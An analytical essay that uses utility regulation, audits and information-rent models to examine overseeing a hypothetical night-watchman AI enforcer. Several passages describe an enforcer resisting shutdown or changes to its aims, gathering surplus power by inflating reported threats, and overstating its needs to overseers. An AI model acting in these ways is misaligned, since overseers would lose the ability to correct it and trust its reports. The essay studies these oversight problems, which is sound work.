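# Utility regulation, audits and regulatory capture as a model for overseeing an AI enforcer

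## An AI enforcer without competitors, and the proposal to audit it

An AI enforcer is an AI system whose task is to enforce a limited set of rules, and which no rival is strong enough to resist. Nobody has built one, but a few writers on the future of AI have proposed it, mainly to prevent war and mass-casualty terrorism in the years when AI systems overtake human abilities. Market discipline is the pressure an ordinary business faces from customers who can leave and rivals who can replace it. An AI enforcer would not face this pressure, because it would have no competitor for unhappy people to switch to.

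Water and electricity companies usually have no local competitors either. Most households have one set of pipes and one set of wires, so a family that dislikes its water company can do little except move. Governments have regulated such companies for about 150 years. A public commission controls prices and conduct, and auditors check the records. In an audit, someone outside an organization checks its conduct or records against a stated standard. If regulation and audits can keep a water company reasonably honest without competitors, perhaps they can do the same for an AI enforcer.

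### The night-watchman proposal

Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* sets out the proposal for such an enforcer most plainly. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI system far beyond human ability. Neyman, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, named his system after the night-watchman state, a government that does nothing except protect people from violence and theft and preserve its own monopoly on force. His system would do that job among countries.

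Neyman assumes that the United States and China are racing to build ASI, that the change from human decision-making to ASI takes only a year or two, and that developers have more or less learned how to make AI systems they can trust. He argues that the period would still be dangerous. Small groups could commit bioterrorism if many people had powerful AI. If only one country had it, a country falling behind might start a nuclear war to avoid losing for good. A jointly built enforcer could be the central part of a treaty that ends the race.

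The night watchman's main duties are to stop countries from invading one another and to prevent catastrophes such as a genocide or the release of a dangerous virus. National governments still handle one-off murders and other small-scale crimes. Neyman gives the example of Russia preparing to invade Poland. The night watchman would warn Russia that the attack cannot succeed and, if Russia went ahead, would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would have to observe the world closely enough to notice such preparations, which Neyman thinks is easy for invasions and somewhat harder for bioterrorism.

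Some of the other duties are much looser. The night watchman would block premature claims to outer space, prevent AI-enforced dictatorships from becoming permanent, and stop underhanded negotiating tactics such as extortion. One commenter objected that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, because they use leverage over the other side. This vagueness is a problem for auditing, which needs a stated standard. An auditor can check whether an army crossed a border, but two honest auditors could easily disagree about whether a trade demand amounted to extortion. The enforcer can do as it likes while they disagree.

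Neyman regards other ASIs as the biggest threat to the night watchman's ability to keep the peace. The night watchman would therefore either prevent training runs that might produce them, or audit the new systems to make sure they won't do anything it would want to stop. The enforcer would then be auditing the only systems that might one day have been able to restrain it. To avoid holding back everyone else's AI forever, it would keep improving itself, and each improvement would raise the level of capability it could safely allow in others. Neyman tentatively suggests that it might earn the resources for this by taking part in the world economy.

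The night watchman would also resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures that its founders had agreed in advance. Neyman wants amendment or retirement to be possible but difficult, requiring a consensus of the world's major powers. He thinks the rule should not name today's powers, because they may no longer be important in a hundred years. For disputes about what the rules mean, he suggests either a body like a court or having the system simulate a chosen panel of people and follow whatever they would agree on. The simulated panel would leave the enforcer working out the limits of its own authority. The consensus rule protects the enforcer from a takeover by one government, but it also lets any major power that benefits from a fault block the repair.

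Most of the safeguards apply before the system starts work. The major powers would agree on a written specification of its duties, then monitor its construction closely enough to verify that the developers trained it on that text and planted no backdoor. In the basic version, no outside body regularly examines the enforcer once it is running. Neyman sketches variants that come closer to such regular examination. One uses three systems, where the first decides what to do, the second verifies that the decision falls within the mandate, and the third acts. Another has American and Chinese enforcers oversee each other. Several commenters were still uneasy. One thought that a global monopoly on violence was alarmingly close to global authoritarianism, and that the risk that it would be corrupted, misaligned or permanent outweighed the benefit.

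Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) extends the idea to space. Neyman wrote his proposal while visiting Forethought, a research organisation, which did not endorse it. In the newer plan, every probe that leaves the solar system carries an enforcer, which keeps a decisive advantage over the colony the probe founds, monitors new ASIs there, and accepts changes to its rules from legitimate authorities. The paper acknowledges that the surveillance would probably have to be fairly extensive, and that a bug shared by identical enforcers would endanger every settlement. It predicts that engineers will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with exactly specified remits, and says its authors would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the system would enforce only its narrow code. Audits become most important if no such proof arrives, or if it covers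 less than people hoped.

### Why Nozick expected one protective agency to win

The American philosopher Robert Nozick made the night-watchman state famous. In 1974 he set out to show that such a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. He began with people who have no government. Each of them may defend his own rights and ask others to help, so neighbours form associations in which everyone answers a member's call. These work badly because everybody is always on call and nobody knows whom to support when two members quarrel. Specialist organisations, which Nozick calls protective agencies, therefore take over the work and sell clients protection and the enforcement of their rights.

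Eventually, clients of two different agencies will have a dispute, and the agencies will disagree about who is right. If the agencies fight and one always wins, the loser's clients are poorly protected and switch to the winner. If each agency wins the battles near its headquarters, people move house or change agency until each agency has its own territory. If the two are evenly matched, constant fighting is so expensive that they agree to accept the rulings of a common court, which makes them branches of one system. In all three cases, almost everyone in a given area ends up under a single authority.

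Nozick argued that the market for protection differs from other markets because the worth of a client's protection depends on how strong other people's protectors are. Someone who buys the second-best car still has a good car, but a client of the second-best agency loses any dispute with a client of the best one. As clients leave the weaker agency, its protection gets worse, and more of them leave.

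The dominant agency then judges the procedures that outsiders use to punish its clients, and forbids those it considers unreliable or unfair. Nozick held that it owes compensation to the people it restrains, and that the cheapest way to compensate them is to protect them too. The agency is then very nearly a state, because although it claims no right that other people lack, only it is strong enough to act on its own view of what is right. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* explains that this worries anarchists because you have no recourse if a monopoly agency protects you badly, charges too much or violates your rights itself.

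Nozick's dominant agency is milder than Neyman's night watchman in one respect. Other agencies may still enter the market and compete for its clients, whereas Neyman's proposal gives the night watchman a duty to forbid others to gain power. Nozick did consider whether the dominant agency could do the same, so as to stay stronger than any alliance against it. But he saw that if the right of self-defence extended that far, everyone else could have used it to forbid the agency from forming in the first place.

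### Three ways to be the only supplier

Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one supplier can serve it at lower total cost than two or more. Write C(Q) for the cost of producing a quantity Q, and divide Q into two parts, Q1 and Q2. The market is a natural monopoly if, for every such division,

C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2).

If a water main costs 100 to lay and each connection costs 1, one company can serve a town of 100 households for 200. Two companies with 50 households each would each lay a main and spend 150, or 300 together. The single company's advantage depends on the main's capacity and the size of the market. If a main could supply only 60 households, a single company would also need two mains and spend 300. In a city of 10,000 households, with a main big enough for all of them, one company would spend 10,100 and two would spend 10,200. The inequality still holds, but the second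 main adds only about 1 per cent to the bill, and people might gladly pay that for a choice of supplier.

McNish's *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem* describes how the classical economists attacked legal monopolies, such as the British East India Company's, in which a government forbids anyone else to trade. They assumed that a monopoly without legal protection would not last, but railways proved them wrong. Competing lines built too much track and fought price wars until all but one company went bankrupt, or the rivals merged or formed cartels. Either way, customers faced monopoly prices. In response, the American antitrust tradition blamed monopoly on unfair conduct and tried to restore competition. The American public utility tradition, which grew out of the state railway commissions of the 1870s, accepted that a large single supplier was often more efficient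 and set out to regulate it.

In a monopoly by force, the supplier physically prevents others from competing, whether or not it also has lower costs or a law on its side.

These distinctions matter most when circumstances change. New technology can eliminate a cost advantage without anyone's permission. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the examples of long-haul trucks, which competed with the railways, and wireless telephones, which became an adequate substitute for wired ones. A legislature can repeal a legal monopoly, but a monopoly by force lasts until its holder gives it up or someone stronger takes it away.

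### Does enforcement fit the definition?

Nozick mentioned economies of scale among the pressures that favour one agency, but his argument works without them. Even if two agencies could each protect half a city for the same total cost as one agency protecting all of it, clients would still move to the stronger one. This is closer to a network effect, where a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Calling the result a natural monopoly is reasonable in ordinary speech, but the inequality above does not describe its cause.

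Private security firms provide some evidence on the cost question. Meehan (2017), in *Do Economies of Scale Exist in Private Protection?*, reasoned that if Nozick was right and these firms are somewhat like protective agencies, the industry should be most concentrated where it is least regulated. He found instead that firms are larger and fewer where regulation is stricter. This is evidence against large natural economies of scale in guarding people and property, and it fits the familiar pattern in which licences and paperwork burden small firms most. The finding bears much less on Nozick's main argument, because security firms work under a state that settles their disputes and would punish them for fighting each other, so the battles that produce his dominant agency never begin.

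The economist David Friedman, who defends competing private protection agencies, guessed that a free market would have closer to 10,000 of them than 3. Judging by present-day police forces, he thought an agency protecting a million people would be far too big to be efficient. An essay at Econlib considers the objection that states have existed and remained stable for thousands of years. It argues that early demand for defence was so small that each locality could support only one firm, that these private monopolies quickly became governments, and that economic growth has since made the market much larger. This explanation may be correct, but it isn't very reassuring, because it means that single protectors have remained long after the original reason for having only one disappeared.

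An AI enforcer's monopoly does not depend on any of this, because it is part of the enforcer's mandate. If building a comparable system became a thousand times cheaper, a natural monopoly would collapse, but Neyman's night watchman would have more training runs to prevent or audit. It exists to control rival systems, which are the counterpart of the trucks that broke the railways' hold. In the terms above, the night watchman is a monopoly by agreement among the founding powers, and once it is in place it is a monopoly by force.

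For the same reason, the enforcer's position does not depend on whether the AI industry is a natural monopoly, which is currently disputed. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that the industry has the structure of one, because training a leading model is expensive, answering one more question with it is cheap, and a popular product gathers data that can improve it. Goldstein and Salib reply that followers catch up quickly and cheaply. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best language model of 2023, and in late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a clearly better one for just over $5 million. If Goldstein and Salib are right, the enforcer would have to suppress or supervise many potential rivals. If they are wrong, one company might dominate the sale of AI services and still have no authority to stop an invasion.

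Like a water company, an AI enforcer is something people cannot leave, and there is a reason not to break it up. A second water main would be expensive, while two enforcers, or an enforcer and a challenger, might go to war. Anyone who considers that danger decisive has ruled out antitrust from the start, and the obvious place to look for a remedy is then the tradition of public utility regulation.

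### What customers do by leaving

In an ordinary market, customers who change supplier unintentionally reveal quality, punish failure and replace the failed supplier. Each customer compares what they get with what they could get elsewhere, so the movement of customers between firms combines many comparisons, including some about things that no inspector thought to measure. A bakery that sells stale bread loses money the same week, without a court having to decide whether the baker was dishonest, careless or unlucky. If the bakery closes, people on the street can still buy bread, because the shop its customers moved to already has staff and flour.

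The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished *exit*, leaving a supplier or organisation, from *voice*, any attempt to improve it from within, such as complaints, protests or votes. When exit is unavailable, Hirschman wrote, voice is "the only way in which dissatisfied customers or members can react" (quoted in strategy+business' *Exit strategies*). The article applies this to investment managers who have to hold the shares in a stock-market index. They cannot sell their stake in a badly run company without departing from the index, so they can only use voice.

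Exit and voice affect each other. A supplier takes a complaint more seriously when the customer could leave, although customers who can leave easily often don't bother to complain. Under an AI enforcer, everyone would have reason to complain, but nobody could strengthen a complaint by threatening to leave. In Nozick's story, one agency becomes dominant because clients are free to leave the agencies that lose, and once it is dominant, they have no other agency to join.

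Audits are an organised form of voice, and they can recover some of the information about quality that customers would otherwise have supplied. However, they do not take away anyone's income or provide an alternative supplier. An auditor who wants a penalty also has to establish that something went wrong, often against a party that knows the facts better, whereas a customer can leave on suspicion alone.

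### Utility terms for an enforcer

Utility regulators think in terms of price, cost, quality and profit. An AI enforcer might not charge fees, so these terms need counterparts before experience with utilities is useful.

| Utility term | For a water company | For an AI enforcer | Examples from a night watchman's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | What households pay | Burden and intrusion | Surveillance of laboratories; limits on training new AI systems |
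| Cost | Pipes, pumps, wages and capital | Powers needed for the task | Enough observation and force to stop an invasion |
| Quality | Clean water, few interruptions | Rights protected and errors made | Attacks prevented; harmless research blocked by mistake |
| Profit | Income above cost | Powers beyond need | Surveillance data put to other uses; more weapons or wealth than the task requires |

A regulator would worry most about the last row, where the translation is weakest. A water company's profit is its revenue minus its costs, but powers have no common unit, so someone has to judge how much surveillance or force is more than the job requires. Neyman's idea that the night watchman might earn its own resources shows how hard that judgement could be. Money the enforcer spends on improving itself is a cost if it needs the improvement to stay ahead of other AI systems. Any spending beyond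 that belongs in the row for profit, and the enforcer is in the best position to know how much it needs.

The comparison applies even if the enforcer does not want power the way shareholders want dividends. An enforcer that honestly overestimated every threat would end up with the same surplus of power and place the same burden on the people living under it.

### The argument for relying on audits

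The case for putting audits in the place of market discipline can now take the form of four premises and a conclusion.

1. Regulators can hold a monopoly to tolerable conduct even though its customers cannot leave.
2. Auditors can learn enough about an AI enforcer to tell whether it keeps to its mandate and holds no more power than it needs.
3. The auditors will report honestly what they learn.
4. Someone can enforce the auditors' findings against the AI enforcer.
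5. Therefore, external audits can take the place of market discipline over an AI enforcer.

The standard in premise 1, "tolerable", is deliberately low. McNish wants to revive utility regulation for parts of the internet, yet calls it a "fool's errand" to try to set a monopoly's prices at the level perfect competition would produce. It would be unfair to ask more of an enforcer's auditors than utility commissions have achieved, although a mistake by an enforcer could do far more harm than a high water bill.

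The record of utilities bears directly only on premise 1, and it comes from human-run companies whose accounts a trained person could follow and whose managers had to obey the courts. How much of it carries over to an AI enforcer depends on the other premises. Premise 2 is in doubt because the enforcer would be far more capable than the people examining it, and premise 3 is harder to rely on if the auditors need its protection or help. On premise 4, a water company that defies its regulator will eventually have to deal with the police, but Neyman's night watchman would be stronger than any police force or army. The closest thing to a higher authority in his proposal is the consensus of major powers, and the night watchman would have to enforce their decisions against itself.

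## How rate-of-return regulation works and what it has achieved

American electricity and gas utilities provide the best-documented test of whether regulators can make a monopoly behave acceptably. Investor-owned companies serve about three quarters of the customers. A state commission gives each company a local monopoly and in return controls its prices, mostly through rate-of-return regulation, which lets the company recover its approved costs plus an allowed percentage on its capital.

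### A rate case from filing to tariff

The commission sets prices in a proceeding called a rate case, which *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) describes. The company starts the case by filing its proposed spending for the next few years. The commission works from a test year, a twelve-month period, past or future, whose costs stand in for those of every year until the next case. If the test year includes an expensive storm and nobody corrects for it, customers keep paying for that storm for years.

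The commission then conducts a prudence review to decide which costs are reasonable. Shareholders bear any costs it rejects. Fuel and wages are fairly easy to check, but capital is harder. Since the 1960s and 1970s, many commissions have let prices follow fuel costs by formula, without a new case. The rate base is the stock of approved capital on which the company earns its return, including power lines, substations, pipelines, repair trucks and office buildings.

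The commission then sets the allowed return and adds everything up:

required revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base).

Suppose a company has a rate base of $10 billion and an allowed return of 8 per cent. The return is then $800 million a year, which covers the interest on the company's debts and a profit for its shareholders. If operating costs are $1.5 billion, depreciation is $400 million and taxes are $200 million, the company may collect $2.9 billion a year. The tariff divides that sum among the customers. If they use 20 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the average price is 14.5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

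Depreciation also reduces the rate base. If the company in the example builds nothing, its rate base falls to $9.6 billion the next year and its permitted return falls from $800 million to $768 million. It therefore has to keep building to keep its profits steady.

The whole proceeding takes about ten months. In the cases that Dunkle Werner and Jarvis collected, the average electricity company asked for an increase of $90 million a year and received $44 million. That gap may overstate how tough the commissions were, because a company that expects a cut can ask for more than it needs. Commissions usually approved a rate base and a cost of debt very close to what the company had proposed, but they set the return for shareholders about one percentage point below the company's request.

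Prices then stay roughly fixed until the next case. Economists call this delay regulatory lag, and a useful side effect is that a company that cuts its costs in the meantime keeps the savings. *The Effects of Economic Regulation* (Joskow and Rose, 1987), a survey of the evidence, cites the argument that lag and prudence reviews distinguish this system from a contract that repays every cost.

### The legal standard for a fair return

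A utility typically raises about half its money by borrowing and half from shareholders. Its loan contracts set the interest on its debt, but the return shareholders require has to be estimated, because it depends on what they expect to earn elsewhere at similar risk. If the company above pays 5 per cent on its debt and the commission allows 11 per cent on equity, the average is 8 per cent. Allowing 12 per cent on equity would cost customers another $50 million a year.

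The leading legal standard comes from the US Supreme Court in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944). The return to shareholders should be "commensurate with returns on investments in other enterprises having corresponding risks", and high enough to keep the company's credit sound and attract new capital. The Court judged a price order by its results and did not prescribe a formula. According to Pennsylvania's guide for its own commission, quoted by Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, no single method is correct and the return is a matter of judgement.

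Commissions have a reason to set the allowed return generously. If it is slightly too high, customers pay a little more and few of them notice. If it is too low, the company cannot raise money, which may eventually lead to blackouts.

### Why a regulated company buys too much capital

Suppose a water company can deal with its leaks either by paying repair crews $10 million a year or by laying new mains for $200 million. Its investors require a 6 per cent return, so the mains would cost $12 million a year (ignoring depreciation), and the crews are cheaper. But the commission allows the company to earn 8 per cent on its investment. Customers would therefore pay $16 million a year for the mains, $4 million more than the investors require. The company prefers the mains because it would only recover the crews' wages, with no profit on top.

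Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, turned this into a general result. Let K be the company's capital, L its labour, w the wage, c the cost of capital and R its revenue. Then

profit = R − wL − cK.

The regulator lets the company keep, after wages, at most a fraction s of its capital, where s is greater than c:

R − wL ≤ sK.

When this limit binds, R − wL equals sK, and so

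profit = (s − c)K.

The only way to earn more within the rule is to have more capital. To see what this does to the company's choices, let λ be the extra profit it would make if the regulator let it keep one more dollar. In this model λ lies between 0 and 1. Maximising profit under the limit gives two conditions:

revenue from one more unit of labour = w

revenue from one more unit of capital = c − λ(s − c)/(1 − λ).

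An unregulated company would stop buying capital when the last unit brought in exactly c. The regulated company buys more, because each unit also raises the amount it may keep. It hires labour in the normal way. It could therefore produce the same output more cheaply with less capital and more labour.

*The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a set of lecture notes, lists as a common mistake the belief that the problem fades as the regulator lowers the allowed rate of return, s, towards the cost of capital, c. To see why this is a mistake, suppose the cost of capital is 6 per cent and a company's income after wages is 20 per cent of its capital, less one percentage point for every $1 billion it has invested.

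| Allowed return | Capital the company chooses | Profit after paying for capital |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (it earns 13%) | $7 billion | $490 million |
| 10% | $10 billion | $400 million |
| 8% | $12 billion | $240 million |
| 7% | $13 billion | $130 million |

A lower limit on the rate of return reduces the company's profit, but the company can meet the limit by spreading its income over more capital. If the allowed rate equals the cost of capital, the company makes no profit above that cost whatever it does, so it has no reason to keep its expenses down.

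The lecture notes mention two remedies. One is regulatory lag, which makes the company pay for a new project while charging the old prices until the commission approves new ones. The other is to audit investment projects, which is what a prudence review does.

Averch and Johnson also found that a regulated company can gain by expanding into other regulated markets, even at a loss. The capital it uses there adds to the base on which it earns its return, so it can afford to drive out competitors whose costs are lower. They had the telephone and telegraph industry in mind.

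### Weak evidence for a famous theory

In the 1970s, economists looked for this effect in electricity companies and got conflicting results. According to Joskow and Rose, three of the best-known studies found too much capital and another found too little. A fifth found too much capital compared with labour but about the right amount compared with fuel. Since capital and fuel make up most of the cost of generating electricity, the fifth study's result suggested the waste was small.

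Joskow and Rose distrusted most of these results, including the ones that supported the theory. Several researchers had used data on single power plants, although the theory is about whole companies, which plan their plants as a system. Most had also judged investments by how they turned out. An oil-fired plant may look wasteful after the oil price triples, even if it was a sensible choice when the company built it.

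By 1970 almost every state had a commission, so there were few unregulated companies to compare with regulated ones. One study compared costs at regulated and unregulated plants, but seven of its nine unregulated plants were in Texas and burned cheap local gas, so their costs would have been low even with regulation.

### Four decades of rate cases

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis had much better data. They assembled more than 3,500 rate cases from 1980 to 2022, covering every major American electricity and gas utility, and asked whether commissions allow shareholders a higher return than shareholders require.

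They estimated the required return with the capital asset pricing model, a standard tool in finance:

required return = safe interest rate + β × market premium.

The market premium is the extra return investors expect from shares over safe government bonds, and β measures how strongly a company's shares move with the market. Both numbers are open to argument, and a company's lawyers will prefer higher ones because they raise the required return. With a safe rate of 4 per cent, a β of 0.6 and a premium of 5 per cent, the required return is 7 per cent. With a β of 0.9 and a premium of 6 per cent, it is 9.4 per cent.

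Under the central assumptions, allowed returns on equity have generally been 2 to 5 percentage points above the return investors require. Under the assumptions most favourable to the companies, they are still 0.5 to 2 points above it. But these favourable assumptions also imply that companies were badly underpaid in the 1980s and 1990s, which is hard to believe because they kept investing heavily. American commissions have also allowed returns up to 4 points higher than British regulators have, yet British utilities still attract investors. Higher risk is unlikely to explain the excess returns, since utilities' credit ratings have barely changed.

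Timing is part of the explanation, because companies can usually decide when to start a rate case. They have a reason to file quickly when interest rates rise and to wait when interest rates fall. Allowed returns did rise faster after interest rates increased than they fell after interest rates decreased. Each additional year that a case's prices stayed in force was associated with a further 0.14 percentage points of excess return. Many commissions also rounded the allowed return to a whole number, even though rounding by half a percentage point is worth $25 million a year on a $10 billion rate base that is half equity.

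*Rate of return regulation revisited* (2026) compares changes in each company's excess return with changes in its capital. When the excess rose by one percentage point, capital assets rose by 2 to 4 per cent. An earlier version of the paper put the increase at 3 to 4 per cent, mainly in local distribution networks, and found no clear change in operating costs. The method removes permanent differences between companies and shocks that hit all of them at once, but it cannot rule out that some commissions wanted more building, perhaps for the jobs, and raised returns to pay for it.

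Dunkle Werner and Jarvis present this as new evidence for the Averch–Johnson effect, and in a loose sense it is. But in the original model, a higher allowed return leads to *less* capital, as the table above shows. The difference probably comes from who sets the price. The company in the model chooses its own price and adds capital until its income is within the limit. In a real rate case, the commission sets the price to cover whatever capital it has approved. The company is limited mainly by how much capital it can get approved, and a higher allowed return gives it more reason to seek approval for more.

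The total cost to customers averages about $7.2 billion a year over three decades, with a range of $3.1 billion to $10.6 billion. Of the $7.2 billion, $6.2 billion is the excess return on capital that the companies would have owned anyway. The remaining $1 billion comes from the extra capital that Averch and Johnson worried about. Some of that capital may be useful, and some may have already existed under a different owner.

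A related distortion appears when equipment becomes obsolete. Gowrisankaran, Langer and Reguant (2024) modelled what happened to coal plants after natural gas became cheap. In their model, thirty years after such a sudden change, a cost-minimising company would have retired 71 per cent more coal capacity than a regulated utility.

### Whether regulation lowered prices

In 1962, George Stigler and Claire Friedland asked what customers would have paid for electricity without a commission. It came as a shock that nobody had properly tested this before. According to Chicago Booth Review (1993), their article is one of two that essentially embody Stigler's legacy on regulation. They compared electricity prices in states with and without a commission, allowing for differences in production costs. Regulated prices were slightly lower, but the difference was generally too small to distinguish from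 chance.

Joskow and Rose give two reasons for caution about concluding, as many readers did, that regulation did nothing. First, in states without commissions, cities usually controlled electricity companies through local franchises or owned them outright, so Stigler and Friedland had compared state regulation with city regulation. Second, the data came from the industry's early decades, when most households used electricity for little besides lighting. As late as 1925, factories generated more than half of their own power. Because customers could so easily do without the electricity companies, the companies could not charge much above cost even where no commission regulated them.

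Later researchers used estimates of costs and demand to calculate what an unregulated monopoly would charge. For electricity, their estimate was 20 to 50 per cent above the actual price. A similar analysis of natural gas pipelines found that regulation had little or no effect.

The electricity share of the excess that Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found is about 3 per cent of the $204 billion of electricity that investor-owned utilities sold in 2019. The two estimates come from different decades and methods, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. Still, an overcharge of a few per cent is tolerable when the alternative is one of 20 per cent or more, and in electricity the commissions seem to have met the modest standard set for them.

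But they did so unevenly. Joskow and Rose describe regulation as restraining companies most when costs are rising, because companies then have to ask for higher prices and the commission can refuse. When costs are steady or falling, a company can leave its prices alone and keep the difference. A regulator that mostly responds to requests will miss this, because the company has no reason to make one.

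### Price caps and what they trade away

In the 1980s Britain chose a different method for its newly privatised utilities. Instead of calculating a fair return, the regulator limits the price and lets it change each year by inflation minus a fixed percentage, X:

new price = old price × (1 + inflation − X).

X is the efficiency improvement the regulator expects. If inflation is 3 per cent and X is 2 per cent, the company may raise a $100 bill to at most $101. The formula stays in place for several years, often five, whatever happens to the company's costs.

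A price cap makes regulatory lag deliberate. A company that finds a way to save $10 per customer each year, starting in the first year of a five-year cap, keeps $50 per customer by the end. If prices followed costs, it would keep nothing. Under the cap, the company also has no special reason to prefer spending on new mains to spending on repair crews, at least until the next review.

In exchange, the regulator accepts other risks. A company can also save $10 by skipping maintenance, and the pipes may not burst until after the review, so price caps need separate quality standards. The regulator must also guess X in advance. If X is too low, the company makes large profits at its customers' expense, and if it is too high, the company may be unable to pay for necessary work. When the cap expires, the regulator reviews costs and capital again to set the next one, which brings back many of the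 old incentives. A saving made in the last year of the cap earns the company $10 instead of $50, so the company may earn more by delaying it until the next cap begins.

### What an AI enforcer's rate base would be

An AI enforcer would not need a return on capital, but its founders would have to decide how much power to give it. The natural rule is to match its powers to the threats it faces. It would get more access to laboratories if more of them became able to make a dangerous virus, and more computing power if rival AI systems improved. Accepted threats would then determine the enforcer's power, as approved capital determines a utility's allowed profit.

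Let T be the amount of threat that the enforcer reports and its overseers accept. Let b be the power it needs for each unit of threat, and a the power they grant. Then

surplus power = (a − b)T,

which has the same form as (s − c)K. The founders would probably choose an a greater than b, for the same reason that commissions allow a generous return: an enforcer with too little power might fail to stop a war. But once there is a safety margin, every threat that the overseers accept adds to the surplus. An imaginary threat adds even more than a real one, because the enforcer needs no power to deal with it. Such an enforcer may gain by finding threats.

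The American figures suggest that checking an AI enforcer for invented threats could miss most of the problem. About six sevenths of the excess cost came from the generous return on ordinary, useful equipment. Likewise, most of an enforcer's surplus could come from the safety margin on real threats, and an audit that confirmed those threats were real would not reduce it.

Timing might matter just as much. The enforcer would have every reason to ask for more power quickly when a threat grew, but somebody else would have to notice when the threat shrank and ask for the power back. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis recommend that commissions review returns on a fixed schedule and make their own estimate before hearing the company's. An enforcer's overseers could do the same, though they would first need a way to estimate threats without its help. They should also expect old powers to linger, as the coal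 plants did, since a surveillance network built against one terrorist group could easily outlast the group.

Averch and Johnson's point about neighbouring markets also has a parallel for the night watchman. If each of its duties came with a separate allowance of power, the night watchman would gain by interpreting the vaguer duties, such as stopping extortion, as broadly as possible, even where national courts could do the work with much less intrusion.

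The founders could try the equivalent of a price cap by fixing the enforcer's powers for five years, regardless of what it reports. Inventing threats would then gain it nothing until the next review. But fixed powers could let rival AI systems catch up, so the cap would need to rise with an index of their progress, as a price cap rises with inflation. Independent statisticians measure inflation, but the enforcer would be the best judge of what rival systems can do, and might be the only one. The enforcer might also save effort where nobody is looking, for example by blocking a whole field of research instead of working out which experiments are dangerous.

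### Where the comparison with a utility fails

The Averch–Johnson argument depends on shareholders who want profit. An AI enforcer has no shareholders, and its developers might be able to build one that does not care how much power it has. The formula for surplus power would still hold, but the enforcer would have no motive to exploit it. That would be an advantage over a water company, if the developers can achieve it and others can confirm that they have.

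It may not be enough, because an enforcer could also seek power simply to do its job well. If its goal is to prevent every attack, another thousand sensors will nearly always help a little, and other people bear the burden of being watched. Similarly, engineers who want to prevent blackouts will ask for a second substation whether or not they care about shareholders' profits.

The more serious difference is that a regulator can't directly measure the attacks an enforcer prevents. An electricity company has a meter on every house, so a commission can compare the company's capital with the energy it delivers. If an army gathers at a border and goes home after the enforcer issues a warning, the enforcer may have stopped a war, or the army may only have been on exercise. Ten years without an invasion could mean that the enforcer has exactly the power it needs, that it has five times too much,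 or that nobody was planning to invade.

Commissions can also use outside prices for comparison. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis could estimate an excess return because investors buy government bonds, company bonds and shares every day, and because Britain regulates similar companies. The power to inspect laboratories or disarm a country has no market price because nobody trades it. Auditors could count the enforcer's satellites and data centres, as a commission counts substations, but to show that half were unnecessary, they would have to know what would have happened without them.

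## What a regulator cannot see, and when audits deter

An AI enforcer would know better than its auditors how much power it needs. Water and electricity companies have the same kind of advantage over the commissions that regulate them. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, attribute this advantage to the company's larger resources, its daily management of production and its direct contact with customers.

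Economists divide what a regulator can't see into hidden information and hidden action. Hidden information is a fact about the company's situation, such as whether its pipes run through soft soil or solid rock. Hidden action is something the company does out of sight, such as how hard its managers bargain with suppliers. A company that reports high costs may have difficult ground or lazy managers, and its accounts could look the same either way.

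### What an honest answer costs

Suppose an AI enforcer protects 100 districts and needs surveillance access in each. One unit of access might be permission to monitor one laboratory. The enforcer needs either 6 or 10 units in every district, depending on how hard the threats are to spot, and only the enforcer knows which. If the overseers ask how many it needs, an enforcer that needs 6 can say 10. It then receives 1,000 units, uses 600 and has 400 left over for other purposes.

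Those 400 units are an information rent, the gain a regulated party makes because the regulator does not know its true costs or needs. Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, worked out the best policy for a regulator who has to rely on the company's own report. The policy must let the company cover its costs and give it no reason to lie.

Let n be the number of districts that the overseers have the enforcer protect after it claims to need 10 units. An enforcer that needs only 6 could make the same claim and keep 4 spare units in each of those districts. It will admit to needing 6 only if the overseers leave it at least as much for telling the truth:

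information rent ≥ (10 − 6) × n.

If n is 100, the rent is 400 and the overseers have gained nothing by asking. They can reduce the rent only by reducing n, which means protecting fewer districts whenever the enforcer claims to need 10.

The best compromise depends on how much the protection is worth. Suppose people would put up with 30 units of surveillance to protect the most endangered district, and that this figure falls steadily to 10 for the hundredth. Every district is then worth protecting, even if it takes 10 units. Let φ be the probability that 6 units are enough. Dropping a district worth v saves 4 units of rent with probability φ, and loses v − 10 with probability 1 − φ. The overseers should drop every district for which

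v < 10 + 4 × φ/(1 − φ).

| Chance that 6 units are enough | Districts protected after a claim of 10 | Spare access for an enforcer that needs 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 93 | 372 units |
| 50% | 80 | 320 units |
| 75% | 40 | 160 units |

At even odds, the overseers leave 20 districts unprotected if the enforcer claims to need 10, even though under the best policy the claim is true and those districts are worth protecting. If the overseers protected them, the enforcer would gain more by lying, and the overseers would have to offer a larger reward for honesty.

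In the table, spare access is worth nothing to anyone except the enforcer. Baron and Myerson allow the regulator to put some value on the company's profit, since it benefits shareholders. The final term of the formula is then multiplied by 1 − α, where α is the value of a dollar of profit. A regulator who values profit as highly as savings for customers sets α at 1 and doesn't need to cut output at all. With an AI enforcer, α could easily be negative, because surplus surveillance is dangerous. If each spare unit did a further unit of harm, α would be −1, and at even odds the overseers should protect only 60 districts after a claim of 10.

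### A menu that sorts the two types

The overseers can put this policy into practice by offering a menu of contracts and letting the enforcer choose. At even odds, the menu would be:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Districts to protect | 100 | 80 |
| Access granted | 920 units | 800 units |
| Result if it needs 6 per district | 320 to spare | 320 to spare |
| Result if it needs 10 per district | 80 short | Exactly enough |

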